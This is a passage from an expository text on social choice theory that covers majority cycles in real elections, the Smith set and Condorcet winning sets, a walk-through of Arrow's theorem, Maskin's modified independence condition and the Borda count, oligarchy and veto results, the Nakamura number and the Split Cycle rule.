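In all, 16 of 1,936 elections, or 0.8 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. The share in the Scottish elections was 1.3 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent under the random model with seven options. The American collection includes 28 elections of officers of the American Psychological Association from 1998 to 2021, all of which had a Condorcet winner. Researchers in this field often use ballots from these elections.

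Both American exceptions were close. In the 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

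Condorcet winners are less common outside public elections. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free ranked-voting website, and only 73.6 per cent had one. These polls tend to have few voters and many options, so exact ties are common, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner without any cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a varied collection of rankings that includes sports results. In 86 per cent of them some option beats every other, and in a further 8 per cent some option beats or ties with every other. For rankings of cities, the figures are only 37 and 28 per cent.

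So cycles are rare when many voters choose among a few parties or candidates, but not in every kind of decision. When three people divide £100 by majority vote, every division loses to another, because two of them can always take what the third has and share it. A split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which loses to 0, 45 and 55, which loses to the original split. Collections of ballots from public elections do not include decisions of this kind.

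### The Smith set

One response to cycles is to use majority comparisons to narrow the options, even when they don't single one out. The Smith set is the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the Minneapolis election, the Smith set contains Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, each of whom beat both remaining candidates by more than 2,000 votes.

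There is always exactly one Smith set. The whole list of options qualifies, since there are no options outside it to beat. Two qualifying groups cannot each contain an option that the other lacks, because each of those options would have to beat the other. So one of the two groups must contain the other, which means there is a single smallest group.

The weakness of the Smith set is that it may exclude nothing. It contains all six options in the example with six voters, and every possible policy under the conditions of McKelvey's theorem. It can also include an option that every voter likes less than another. In the example with D, all four options belong to the Smith set because D beats A, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, yet every voter prefers C to D.

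### Sets that no outside option beats

In 2011 Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine suggested a different approach, the Condorcet winning set. This is a set of options where, for every option outside it, fewer than half the voters prefer that option to every member of the set. Each voter in effect judges the set by the member they like best. In Condorcet's example, any two options form such a set, because only one voter in three prefers the third option to both.

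Elkind and colleagues showed that a small set is always enough when there are few options. Some option beats at least half of the others, so one can build the set by adding that option, crossing out the options it beats and repeating with those left. A list of 1,000 options needs at most ten rounds. They also found elections in which no two options are enough, and a later computer search showed that the smallest such election has six voters and six options. These results left open whether some fixed number is enough for every election, however many options there are.

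Work by Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang in 2020 implied that 32 options always suffice. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues reduced this to six, and *A few good choices* (2025), by Song, Nguyen and Lin, reduced it to five.

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the argument for five candidates. It uses a lottery over the options and a threshold t between 0 and 1. A voter rates an option highly if she prefers it to a random draw from the lottery with probability above t.

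1. For any t, there is a lottery such that no option is rated highly by more than a fraction 1 − t of the voters. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to find a lottery that gives weight only to the options most often rated highly against that same lottery.
2. Draw one option from this lottery. For any given voter, there is a chance of at least 1 − t that she rates highly every option she prefers to the one drawn. Call such a voter covered.
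3. Draw five options independently. The chance that none of them covers a given voter is at most t⁵, so at least one set of five or fewer options leaves no more than a fraction t⁵ of the voters uncovered.
4. If a voter prefers some outside option to the whole set, then either she is uncovered or she rates that option highly. The fraction of such voters is at most t⁵ + (1 − t).

At t ≈ 0.67 this total is about 0.465, less than half. With four draws the smallest possible total is about 0.53, so the argument needs at least five. With two draws the smallest total is 0.75, so every election has a pair of options such that no third option is preferred to both by more than three quarters of the voters.

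Nobody knows whether five is the minimum. Three options are conjectured to always suffice, and no known election needs four. In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) used a computer to prove the conjecture for every election with fewer than nine options and any number of voters. They represented the electorate by the share of voters with each ranking, then searched for the shares that make the best set of three as vulnerable as possible. If the conjecture is true, it holds only narrowly, because in some elections every set of three faces an outside option that almost half the voters prefer to all three.

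Better bounds exist for some kinds of election. When voters and options are points on a plane and voters prefer closer options, four options suffice, according to *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026). McKelvey's theorem concerns the same setting, where there is usually no stable single option. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) reports a result of Elkind and colleagues that if all rankings are equally likely and the number of options is fixed, two options almost always suffice once there are enough voters.

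A Condorcet winning set suits a shortlist or a committee better than an office with one holder. Another drawback is that an election can have several such sets but only one Smith set. In Condorcet's example, A and B form one Condorcet winning set, as do B and C, and C and A. A rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally cannot choose one of these pairs, for the same reason that it cannot choose a single winner from these ballots.

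## Arrow's theorem and the condition majority rule breaks

Arrow's theorem rules out solving the problem of majority cycles by finding a better way to compare options two at a time. Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no social welfare function meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and non-dictatorship all at once.

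Arrow's theorem also requires the output to be a ranking. This fifth condition is part of the definition of a social welfare function, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it separately. For each of the five conditions, some rule meets the other four. Listing the options alphabetically breaks only weak Pareto, copying one person's ranking breaks only non-dictatorship, and the Borda count breaks only IIA. Pairwise majority rule fails to produce a ranking for some profiles, so it breaks only the ranking condition if applied to every profile, and only unrestricted domain if applied just to the profiles where it yields a ranking.

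### From one pair to every pair

Cato notes that most published proofs use decisive groups and take the same two steps. Gammie checked Sen's version by computer in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*.

A group is decisive if its members' shared strict preference always becomes the collective one, whatever the others prefer. A group has a weaker power over a pair of alternatives, x and y, if x ranks above y collectively whenever all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Under Arrow's conditions, a group that has this weaker power over a single pair is decisive on every pair.

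Suppose a group G prevails on x over y against everyone else, and let z be any third option. Take a profile in which the members of G rank x above y and y above z. Everyone else ranks y above both x and z, and orders x and z in any way.

1. The collective ranking places x above y, because G prevails on that pair.
2. It places y above z by weak Pareto, because everybody prefers y to z.
3. It therefore places x above z, by transitivity.
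4. By IIA, the collective ranking of x and z depends only on how people rank x against z. The members of G all prefer x, and the others may prefer either. So x comes out above z whenever the members of G prefer it, and G is decisive on x over z.

A symmetric argument replaces x with z. Let the members of G rank z, x, y, and let everyone else put x below both z and y. Then society ranks z above x by weak Pareto and x above y because G prevails, so it ranks z above y. Everyone outside G may rank z and y in either order, so G is decisive on z over y.

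Repeating these replacements shows that G is decisive for every other pair. Since G is decisive for x over z, it is also decisive for y over z, and therefore for y over x. The replacements also show that G is decisive for x over y even when not everyone else disagrees.

### From a group to one person

By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is a decisive group. The next step is to show that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts and consider this profile:

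| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of G | x | y | z |
| Second part of G | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All members of G prefer y to z, so y is above z in the collective ranking. There are two possibilities for x and z.

- If x is above z, the first part of G has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers x to z. By IIA it prevails whenever people divide in this way over x and z, so it is decisive on every pair.
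- If x is not above z, then z is at least as high as x. Since y is above z, transitivity puts y above x. Only the second part of G prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive.

Either way, one part of G is decisive. That part can be split again, and so on until one person is left. With 1,000 voters, halving the group each time takes at most ten rounds. The last person's strict preferences always prevail, so that person is a dictator. (With infinitely many voters the splitting might never end, which is why the theorem assumes a finite number.)

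### Where majority rule leaves the proof

With one voter in each row, the table gives Condorcet's three-voter cycle. Under pairwise majority rule, any two voters are a decisive group because together they outvote the third. Let G consist of voters 1 and 2.

| Step in the proof | Result under majority rule |
|---|---|
| G is decisive, so y is above z | Holds: y beats z by 2 to 1 |
| Either x is above z, or z is at least as high as x | Holds: z beats x by 2 to 1 |
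| y is above z and z is above x, so y is above x | Fails: x beats y by 2 to 1 |

If the group preference were transitive, voter 2 would decide between x and y against both other voters. Majority rule instead ranks x above y, as voters 1 and 3 do. It avoids a dictator by allowing the group preference to be intransitive.

The rest of the proof holds for majority rule, which compares every pair of alternatives in every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. The extension from one pair to every pair also holds, since a group that outvotes everyone else on one pair can outvote them on any other.

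With only two voters, ties can prevent majority rule from producing a ranking. Suppose one voter ranks the options z, x, y and the other ranks them y, z, x. Then x ties with y and y ties with z, so a ranking would have to place x and z level. But both voters prefer z to x. Raising the threshold does not help, because a rule that declares a tie unless the vote is unanimous fails on the same profile.

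Every rule that meets the other conditions must give an intransitive result for some profile. If its results were always transitive, the proof would show that it has a dictator. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove this directly, extending a proof by D'Antoni that covers only voters who are never indifferent. They also show that some profile must produce a cycle through all the options. This is worse than a cycle of three, which could leave another option that beats all the others.

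### How the Borda count breaks IIA

The Borda count always gives a ranking, because it orders the options by their total scores. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, shows what it gives up with an example of 100 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | x | z | y |
| 55 | y | x | z |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, x has 145 points, y has 110 and z has 45. If the 45 voters change their ranking to x, y, z, x still has 145 points but y has 155. The collective ranking of x and y has reversed, although no voter has changed their ranking of the two.

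Arrow's proof also breaks down at a different step for the Borda count than for majority rule. With four voters and three options, any three voters who prefer one option to another are decisive, since they give it a lead of at least three points and the fourth can take back only two. If two of these three voters rank the options x, y, z, the third ranks them y, z, x and the fourth ranks them z, x, y, the scores are 5 for x, 4 for y and 3 for z, which is a proper ranking.

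Here x is above z although only two voters prefer it. By IIA, x would have to beat z whenever the same two voters prefer x and the other two prefer z. But if the other two both rank the options z, y, x, all three options tie with four points each. Nobody has changed their ranking of x against z, yet x no longer beats z. The pair of voters is therefore not decisive, so the proof cannot continue.

### Two conditions with one name

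Arrow's condition is easy to confuse with the one named after the mathematician John Nash, which requires a winner to still win after some losing options drop out. In the example of 45 and 55 voters, suppose x wins with 145 points and z then withdraws. If the group keeps the original scores, x still wins and Nash's condition holds. If the group counts again with only x and y, y wins by 55 to 45 and Nash's condition fails. Arrow's condition fails under both procedures, because moving z on 45 ballots reverses the original ranking of x and y.

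A rule can also meet Arrow's condition but break Nash's. Suppose a group copies Ann's ranking when there are three options and Bob's when there are two. For any fixed list of options, the group's ranking of a pair depends only on one person's preference between them. But if a losing option drops out of the three, Bob's favourite of the remaining two wins, even if it lost before.

Arrow may have confused his condition with Nash's. He defended his own with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings, arguing that the choice among the surviving candidates should not depend on what people thought of the dead one. But a death changes which candidates are available and normally leaves everyone's rankings as they were, so the example seems to support Nash's condition. The philosopher Bengt Hansson made this criticism in 1973, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus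 Tideman argued against it in 1991.

The example supports Arrow's condition if we also assume that the result among the survivors should match that of a fresh vote between them. A fresh vote would collect no opinions about the dead candidate, so two profiles that agree on the survivors would have to produce the same result. But this assumes that opinions about the dead candidate tell us nothing useful about the others, and critics of the condition deny that.

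In 1963 Arrow also argued that people can observe preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. That argument does not justify ignoring an option on the ballot. In the 2000 American election, for instance, voters' opinions of Nader were as easy to observe as their opinions of Gore and Bush.

### Vote splitting and tactical voting

Maskin thinks the best argument for IIA is that it prevents vote splitting. He gives a variant of the earlier example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

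| Percentage of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25 | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35 | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. Maskin represents Rubio's withdrawal by having every voter rank him last, which keeps the list of options the same. Once the 25 per cent who support Rubio rank him last, Kasich has 60 per cent of the first places and wins. No voter has changed how they rank Kasich against Trump, so plurality rule violates IIA. A rule that satisfies IIA and ranks Kasich above Trump without Rubio must also do so with Rubio in the race.

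This argument connects the two conditions called IIA. Nash's condition applies directly when a candidate withdraws, and Arrow's applies if withdrawal is treated as a move to last place. But Arrow's condition also covers every other change in a third option's position, and vote splitting doesn't justify covering those changes. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, z never takes first-place votes from the other options.

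The other main defence of IIA is that it limits tactical voting. The Borda count is open to it, as the 21-voter election showed, and the political scientist Iain McLean argued that without IIA "you have gross manipulability". Proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem connect IIA with resistance to tactical voting more generally. This is a reason to want IIA in a voting method, but a weaker one when an official or economist already knows people's preferences and wants to rank policies by them.

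### What IIA leaves out

Critics usually object that IIA discards evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another, as in the example of Gore, Nader and Bush. IIA also prevents a voting rule from using the fact that each voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose two people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, while a third prefers y to x, z to y and x to z. Their votes on each pair give the same totals as the three rankings in Condorcet's example. It is unsurprising that three people with cyclical preferences produce a collective cycle. Pairwise majority rule gives the same result for three people with consistent rankings because it depends only on these totals.

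Some information about fairness is also lost. Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. A division is envy-free if neither person would rather have the other's basket. If one apple and one orange move from Bob to Ann, Ann prefers the new division and Bob prefers the old one, because each wants more fruit. Depending on how they value apples against oranges, only the old division may be envy-free, or only the new one.

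A rule that favours envy-free divisions would approve the transfer in one case and reject it in the other. This violates IIA, because Ann's and Bob's preferences between the two divisions are the same in both cases. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that he traces to Hansson and Elisha Pazner. Under it, the collective ranking of two options can also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them.

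A group could instead ask voters for more information. Suppose an odd number of voters grade each option on a scale from "excellent" to "terrible", and the group ranks the options by their middle grades. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. The comparison of x with y depends only on the grades of x and y, and the middle grades always produce a ranking. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version called majority judgment.

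Grades help only if voters mean roughly the same thing by them. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", grades can carry no more information than rankings, and Morreau showed that a close relative of Arrow's theorem then applies. Sen found that numerical measures of utility also fail to avoid the impossibility unless one person's utility can be compared with another's. Maskin objects that one can test whether somebody prefers x to y by offering a choice, but there is no comparable test of how strong the preference is, and voters have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options.

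### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin instead infers strength of preference from the rankings themselves. His modified IIA requires two profiles to produce the same collective ranking of x and y if each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles and places the same number of options between them. Arrow's IIA requires this even when the number of options between them differs, so it is the stronger condition.

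Maskin justifies using the number of options in between by imagining an observer who knows a voter's ranking but not how much the voter values each option. Suppose the three values are 10, 6 and 1, and the observer initially considers every way of assigning them to x, y and z equally likely. The difference between x and y is 9 if the voter ranks z between them, 4 if z is last and 5 if z is first. Whatever the three values are, the difference is greatest when z is in between. This difference is also exactly twice the average of the other two, which matches the points the Borda count awards. With more options, the ratios depend on how the values are distributed.

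The Borda count meets modified IIA because each ballot adds to x's lead over y the number of places by which x is ahead. Plurality rule does not meet it, because in the example based on the 2016 primaries the winner changes when Rubio's supporters move him to the bottom, even though they rank nobody between Kasich and Trump before or after the move. Runoff voting also fails if 35 per cent support Rubio and 25 per cent support Kasich. Kasich is then eliminated and Trump beats Rubio, but if Rubio's supporters move him to the bottom, Kasich wins outright.

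Maskin proved that only the Borda count meets modified IIA together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and two technical conditions, ranking consistency and continuity. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking is also top for all the voters together. Continuity rules out certain sudden changes in the result when the shares of voters with each ranking change slightly. His proof assumes a continuous mass of voters with strict rankings.

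The main idea is clearest when every voter holds one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example. Suppose a third of the voters hold each ranking. As in the earlier argument about ties, renaming the options one place round the cycle gives the same ballots. If x came out above y, anonymity and neutrality would also put y above z and z above x. That would be a cycle, so x and y must tie.

Two of the three rankings, xyz and zxy, put x one place above y, and the third, yzx, puts y two places above x. Modified IIA therefore requires a tie whenever xyz and zxy together make up two thirds of the ballots. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y if their share is larger and below y if it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because y's two-place lead on each yzx ballot offsets x's one-place leads on two of the other ballots. Majority rule puts x above y once the share passes one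 half instead of two thirds, which is why a profile of equal thirds gives a cycle.

### How much the modified condition settles

Modified IIA alone does not lead to the Borda count when there are three options. Maskin describes a rule devised by Gabriel Gendler that meets all of Maskin's conditions except ranking consistency. The rule divides the six possible rankings into two families, {xyz, yzx, zxy} and {xzy, zyx, yxz}. It then works like a Borda count in which each ballot is weighted by 6 plus the fraction of voters whose ballots belong to the same family.

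This is compatible with modified IIA because the places of x and y on a ballot determine its family. For example, a ballot belongs to the family containing xyz if x is one place above y or two places below it. Suppose 39 per cent of voters rank x, z, y, 41 per cent rank y, x, z, and 20 per cent rank y, z, x. For every 100 voters, the ordinary Borda count gives y 122 points and x 119. Gendler's rule gives ballots in the larger family a weight of 6.8 and the rest 6.2, which is just enough to put x ahead. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs other rules for three options that are much further from the Borda count.

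These alternatives disappear when there are four or more options. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that for a finite electorate, the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse, and a rule that always declares a complete tie. Weak Pareto excludes the last two, so ranking consistency and continuity are unnecessary. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's theorem to finite electorates by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences should not affect the result too much.

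With four or more options, anyone who wants to treat voters and options equally and respect unanimity has to accept the Borda count if they accept modified IIA. For them, an objection to the Borda count is also an objection to modified IIA.

Maskin's own example of 45 and 55 voters raises a serious objection. Every voter ranks z directly below x. Without z, y beats x by 55 to 45, but with z on the ballot the Borda count elects x, although 55 per cent of the voters rank y first. The supporters of x could therefore win by entering a slightly worse version of their own candidate. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. Modified IIA prevents that, but not this manoeuvre, because z only moves from the bottom to the middle.

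Maskin treats the position of z as evidence that the 45 voters care more about x beating y. But if z is on the ballot because it resembles x, its position is weak evidence of how much they dislike y. His argument assumes that the observer has no reason to expect any option to be better than another. This is plausible when people choose a rule long before they know the options, but much less so once parties choose their candidates with the rule in mind.

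Even without such tactics, the Borda count can override very large majorities when there are many options. With ten options, x finishes above y if 89 per cent of the voters rank y directly above x and the other 11 per cent rank x first and y last.

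## Asking for less than a full collective ranking

Another response to Arrow's theorem keeps IIA but drops the requirement of a full ranking. A group that only needs to choose a winner doesn't need a full ranking, as long as there is always some option that no other option beats. Majority rule violates only the ranking condition, so it might satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if that one were weakened.

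Arrow first defended the condition by saying that collective preferences should reflect rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected that this transfers a property of individuals to groups. In 1963 Arrow argued instead that transitivity makes a choice independent of the path taken to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Charles Plott later made this idea precise. A group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. The result should not depend on how the options are divided, but it does in Condorcet's cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Starting with the sets {A, B} and {B, C} leaves A and B, so A wins. Starting with {A, C} and {B, C} leaves C and B, so B wins.

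### Two weaker conditions

Quasi-transitivity requires only strict preference to be transitive: if x P y and y P z, then x P z. In the earlier example, where one voter ranks the options z, x, y and the other y, z, x, majority rule places z above x and ties both with y. This is not a ranking, but it is quasi-transitive because it contains only one strict preference.

Acyclicity requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. In an earlier example with four voters, two rank the options x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and one ranks them z, x, y, so x beats y and y beats z, while x and z tie. Quasi-transitivity fails because x does not beat z, but acyclicity holds because there is no cycle.

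Acyclicity is enough to guarantee an undefeated option when the number of options is finite. Suppose we start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it. Without cycles, we can never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

Plott showed that quasi-transitivity is also enough for path independence, but acyclicity is not. In the example with four voters, x is the only undefeated option of the three. But if the group first chooses between x and y and then compares the winner with z, x and z tie.

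Majority rule fails even the weaker of the two conditions, because Condorcet's example produces a cycle of strict preferences, though a similar rule might satisfy the weaker condition.

### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed dropping the assumption that collective indifference is transitive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, shows where this leads, in a proof that dates from 1969. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and a rule meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA. If its results are always complete and quasi-transitive, there is exactly one group, the oligarchy, with two powers:

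- If all its members strictly prefer x to y, then x is above y.
- If any member strictly prefers x to y, then y is not above x.

Any disagreement between members therefore produces a tie. Gibbard called this a *liberum veto* oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a measure. A dictatorship is the special case in which the oligarchy has only one member.

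Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto, so there must be a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose at least one member of G prefers x to y and at least one does not, and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, z, y |
| Other members of G | y, x, z (or x and y tied, then z) |
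| Everyone else | z, then x and y in any order |

1. All members of G prefer x to z, so x is above z.
2. If y were above x, then y would also be above z, because strict preference is transitive.
3. Only the "other members of G" prefer y to z, so they would have prevailed alone on that pair. The step from one pair to every pair uses only strict preferences and still works here, so they would be decisive.
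4. But G is the smallest decisive group, so y cannot be above x. By IIA, the same is true whenever voters divide in this way over x and y.

Arrow's proof then splits G until one person is left. The splitting uses the inference that if y is above z and z is level with x, then y is above x. This inference is not valid under quasi-transitivity, so the splitting can stop at a group with several members.

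### What anonymity does to an oligarchy

If a rule treats voters alike, everyone must belong to the oligarchy. Suppose Ann belonged and Bob did not. If every member preferred x to y and Bob preferred y to x, x would be ranked above y. If Ann and Bob then swapped rankings, Ann's veto would keep x from being ranked above y. But anonymity requires the result to stay the same when two voters swap rankings.

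When everyone is an oligarch, any disagreement counts as a tie, even one of 999 voters to 1. Sen proved that only one rule remains if the Pareto condition is strengthened slightly, so that x must rank above y whenever somebody prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. This is the Pareto extension rule, which ranks one option above another in exactly those cases and treats every other pair as tied.

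The Pareto extension rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except full transitivity, and it is anonymous, neutral and path independent. But it seldom decides anything. In the 21-voter election, the only unanimous preference is for B over D, so the rule leaves A, B and C undefeated, although A loses every head-to-head contest. Gibbard (2014) calls a *liberum veto* oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory" in a companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*.

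A group could instead keep full transitivity and leave some pairs unranked. Weymark proved that this also leads to an oligarchy, but disagreement among its members leaves a pair unranked instead of tied. If no voter is indifferent between any options, both versions leave the same options undefeated. Both involve a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking many pairs.

### Acyclic rules and vetoes

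A voter has a veto if y never ranks above x when that voter strictly prefers x to y. Under an acyclic rule, voters with vetoes need not form an oligarchy, because they may be unable to get their way even when they all agree. Leaving abstentions aside, a resolution in the United Nations Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, so the five can block a resolution but cannot pass one alone. If the council compared options in pairs by this test and declared a tie whenever neither passed, no cycle could arise, because every permanent member would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

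However, the results would not always be quasi-transitive. Suppose the five permanent members rank the options x, y, z, four other members rank them z, x, y, another four y, z, x, and the last two z, y, x. Then x beats y and y beats z with nine votes each, but only the permanent members prefer x to z, so x and z tie.

In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that a rule must give some voter a veto if it is acyclic for every profile and satisfies the Pareto condition, IIA and positive responsiveness. Ferejohn and Grether state these assumptions in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977). May's theorem explains part of this result, because a rule that was also anonymous and neutral would have to be pairwise majority rule, which can produce cycles. A rule that meets the four assumptions must therefore treat voters or options unequally, and it must give some voter a veto.

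Positive responsiveness is a strong assumption because it requires any tie to break when a single voter changes their mind. Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, proves that some voter still has a veto under a much weaker version, in which a tie must break only when roughly a third of all voters reverse their preference in the same direction. When there are many options, some voter has a veto even if a tie must break only when all but two of the voters switch.

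Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved a different veto theorem in 1977, which Holliday and Pacuit discuss in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020). Blau and Deb replaced positive responsiveness with the weaker condition of monotonicity (extra support never harms an option) and added neutrality. They showed that if the voters are divided into no more groups than there are options, some group has a veto whenever its members agree. If there are at least as many options as voters, each voter can be a separate group, so some individual has a veto.

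The proof builds a cycle. Suppose there are three options and three groups, none with a veto. The first group ranks the options y, z, x, the second z, x, y, and the third x, y, z. Only the first group prefers y to x. Since it has no veto, it can be unanimous about some pair and still lose. By neutrality that pair could be x and y, and by monotonicity the group still loses if everyone else opposes it, so x is collectively ranked above y. Similarly, y is above z because only the second group objects, and z is above x because only the third does. The same construction works for any number of options.

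A more limited veto arises even without neutrality and monotonicity. Blair and Pollak (1982) assumed only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, IIA and weak Pareto, and showed that when there are more options than voters, somebody can veto at least a certain number of pairs. The share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows.

### How large a majority prevents cycles

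When voters outnumber options, a rule need not give any individual a veto. But Blau and Deb's theorem implies that an anonymous rule must still require large majorities. Suppose 12 voters choose among three options and are divided into three groups of four. Under the theorem, one of the groups has a veto, so by anonymity every group of four does. If nobody is indifferent, x can therefore rank above y only if at least nine voters prefer x.

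Requiring nine of the twelve votes also prevents cycles among three alternatives. A voter who prefers x to y and y to z cannot also prefer z to x, so each voter can support at most two of the three links in such a cycle. Twelve voters can therefore give the links at most 24 votes in total, but a cycle would need 27. A threshold of eight does allow a cycle. If four voters hold each of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, every link gets exactly eight votes.

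A voter can agree with at most k − 1 links of a cycle of k options, so with n voters, at least one link has no more than n(k − 1)/k votes. This limit is highest when the cycle contains all m options. A rule that ranks one option above another only if more than a fraction (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer it, and otherwise declares a tie, can therefore never produce a cycle. Any lower threshold allows one, because the voters can divide as equally as possible among m rankings that follow the same circular order but start at different options.

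| Options | Votes needed out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 |
| 6 to 11 | 11 |
| 12 or more | 12 |

With 12 or more options, the rule requires unanimity, so everyone has a veto. In a large electorate, the threshold is just over 80 per cent for five options and just over 90 per cent for ten.

The drawback is that many clear majorities count as ties. The 21-voter election has four options, so the threshold is 16 votes, and only B's unanimous victory over D reaches it. A, B and C are all undefeated, as under the Pareto extension rule.

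High thresholds also make ties hard to break. With 12 voters and a threshold of nine, an 8–4 vote for y is a tie. If four of y's supporters switch to x, the vote is 8–4 for x, which is still a tie. A fifth supporter would have to switch for x to win. The rule avoids Duggan's theorem without giving anyone a veto because breaking a tie can take slightly more than a third of the voters.

### The Nakamura number

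The same reasoning extends to rules that give voters unequal power. A group is winning if its shared preference prevails over everyone else's. The Nakamura number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, is the smallest number of winning groups with no member common to all of them. A rule that decides each pair of options by winning groups can produce a cycle exactly when there are at least that many options.

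Each link of a cycle needs the support of a winning group. A voter who belonged to all these groups would have cyclical preferences, so the groups cannot have a member in common. Conversely, a cycle can arise if there are enough winning groups with no common member to assign one to each link. Every voter is then missing from at least one group and can rank the options in the cycle's order, starting just after that group's link.

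*Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives the Nakamura number for n voters with equal votes and a threshold of q as n/(n − q), rounded up. With 12 voters and a threshold of nine, each winning group can leave out at most three voters, so it takes four groups for every voter to be left out of at least one. The Nakamura number is therefore four, and cycles need at least four options. If somebody has a veto, that voter belongs to every winning group, so the Nakamura number is infinite and no cycle can occur.

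Unequal votes do not by themselves help. In the earlier example of four voters with two, one, one and one votes, three votes are enough to win. The winning groups include the first and second voters, the first and third, and the last three. No voter belongs to all three of these groups, so the Nakamura number is 3, the same as for ordinary majority rule with three voters.

Even with an unlimited number of options, a group can sometimes guarantee an undefeated option without requiring unanimity. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that when policies vary in d dimensions within fixed limits, and each voter prefers policies closer to an ideal point, requiring more than d/(d + 1) of the voters to defeat a policy always leaves at least one undefeated. For a budget with two items, that means more than two thirds, or nine of 12 councillors. For the three councillors in the example of McKelvey's theorem,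 it still means all three.

### Relaxing independence as well

Holliday and Pacuit avoid vetoes and high thresholds by weakening both IIA and the ranking condition. Their rule, Split Cycle, starts with the ordinary majority results. In each majority cycle, it marks the victory or victories with the smallest margin. It then discards all marked victories and counts the rest as defeats.

In the cycle from the 2021 Minneapolis council election, the narrowest victory was Worlobah's over Arab, by 15 votes. Split Cycle discards it, which leaves Arab undefeated. The remaining defeats are acyclic, but they are not quasi-transitive because Arab defeats Gordon and Gordon defeats Worlobah, yet Arab does not defeat Worlobah. Split Cycle's defeats can never form a cycle, because such a cycle would also be a majority cycle, and the rule would have discarded its narrowest victory.

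Split Cycle violates IIA because whether one option defeats another can depend on how voters rank the remaining options. If enough voters had moved Gordon below Worlobah, the cycle would have disappeared and Worlobah's 15-vote victory over Arab would have counted. Holliday and Pacuit replace IIA with a condition they call Coherent IIA. If x defeats y in one election and every voter ranks x against y the same way in a second, x must still defeat y, unless the second election has new or stronger majority cycles involving x and y. They prove that Split Cycle declares the most defeats of any rule that meets this condition and five others, including anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity.

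Weakening IIA in this way would not be enough if the result still had to be a ranking. Coherent IIA prevents the collective preference between x and y from reversing while every voter's preference between them stays the same. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that with at least four options, any rule that prevents such reversals, satisfies weak Pareto and always produces a full ranking gives some voter a veto.

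Split Cycle always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but otherwise it can leave several options undefeated. In Condorcet's example the margins are all the same, so the rule discards all three victories and the group needs some other way to choose.

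## Individual rights against majorities and against unanimity

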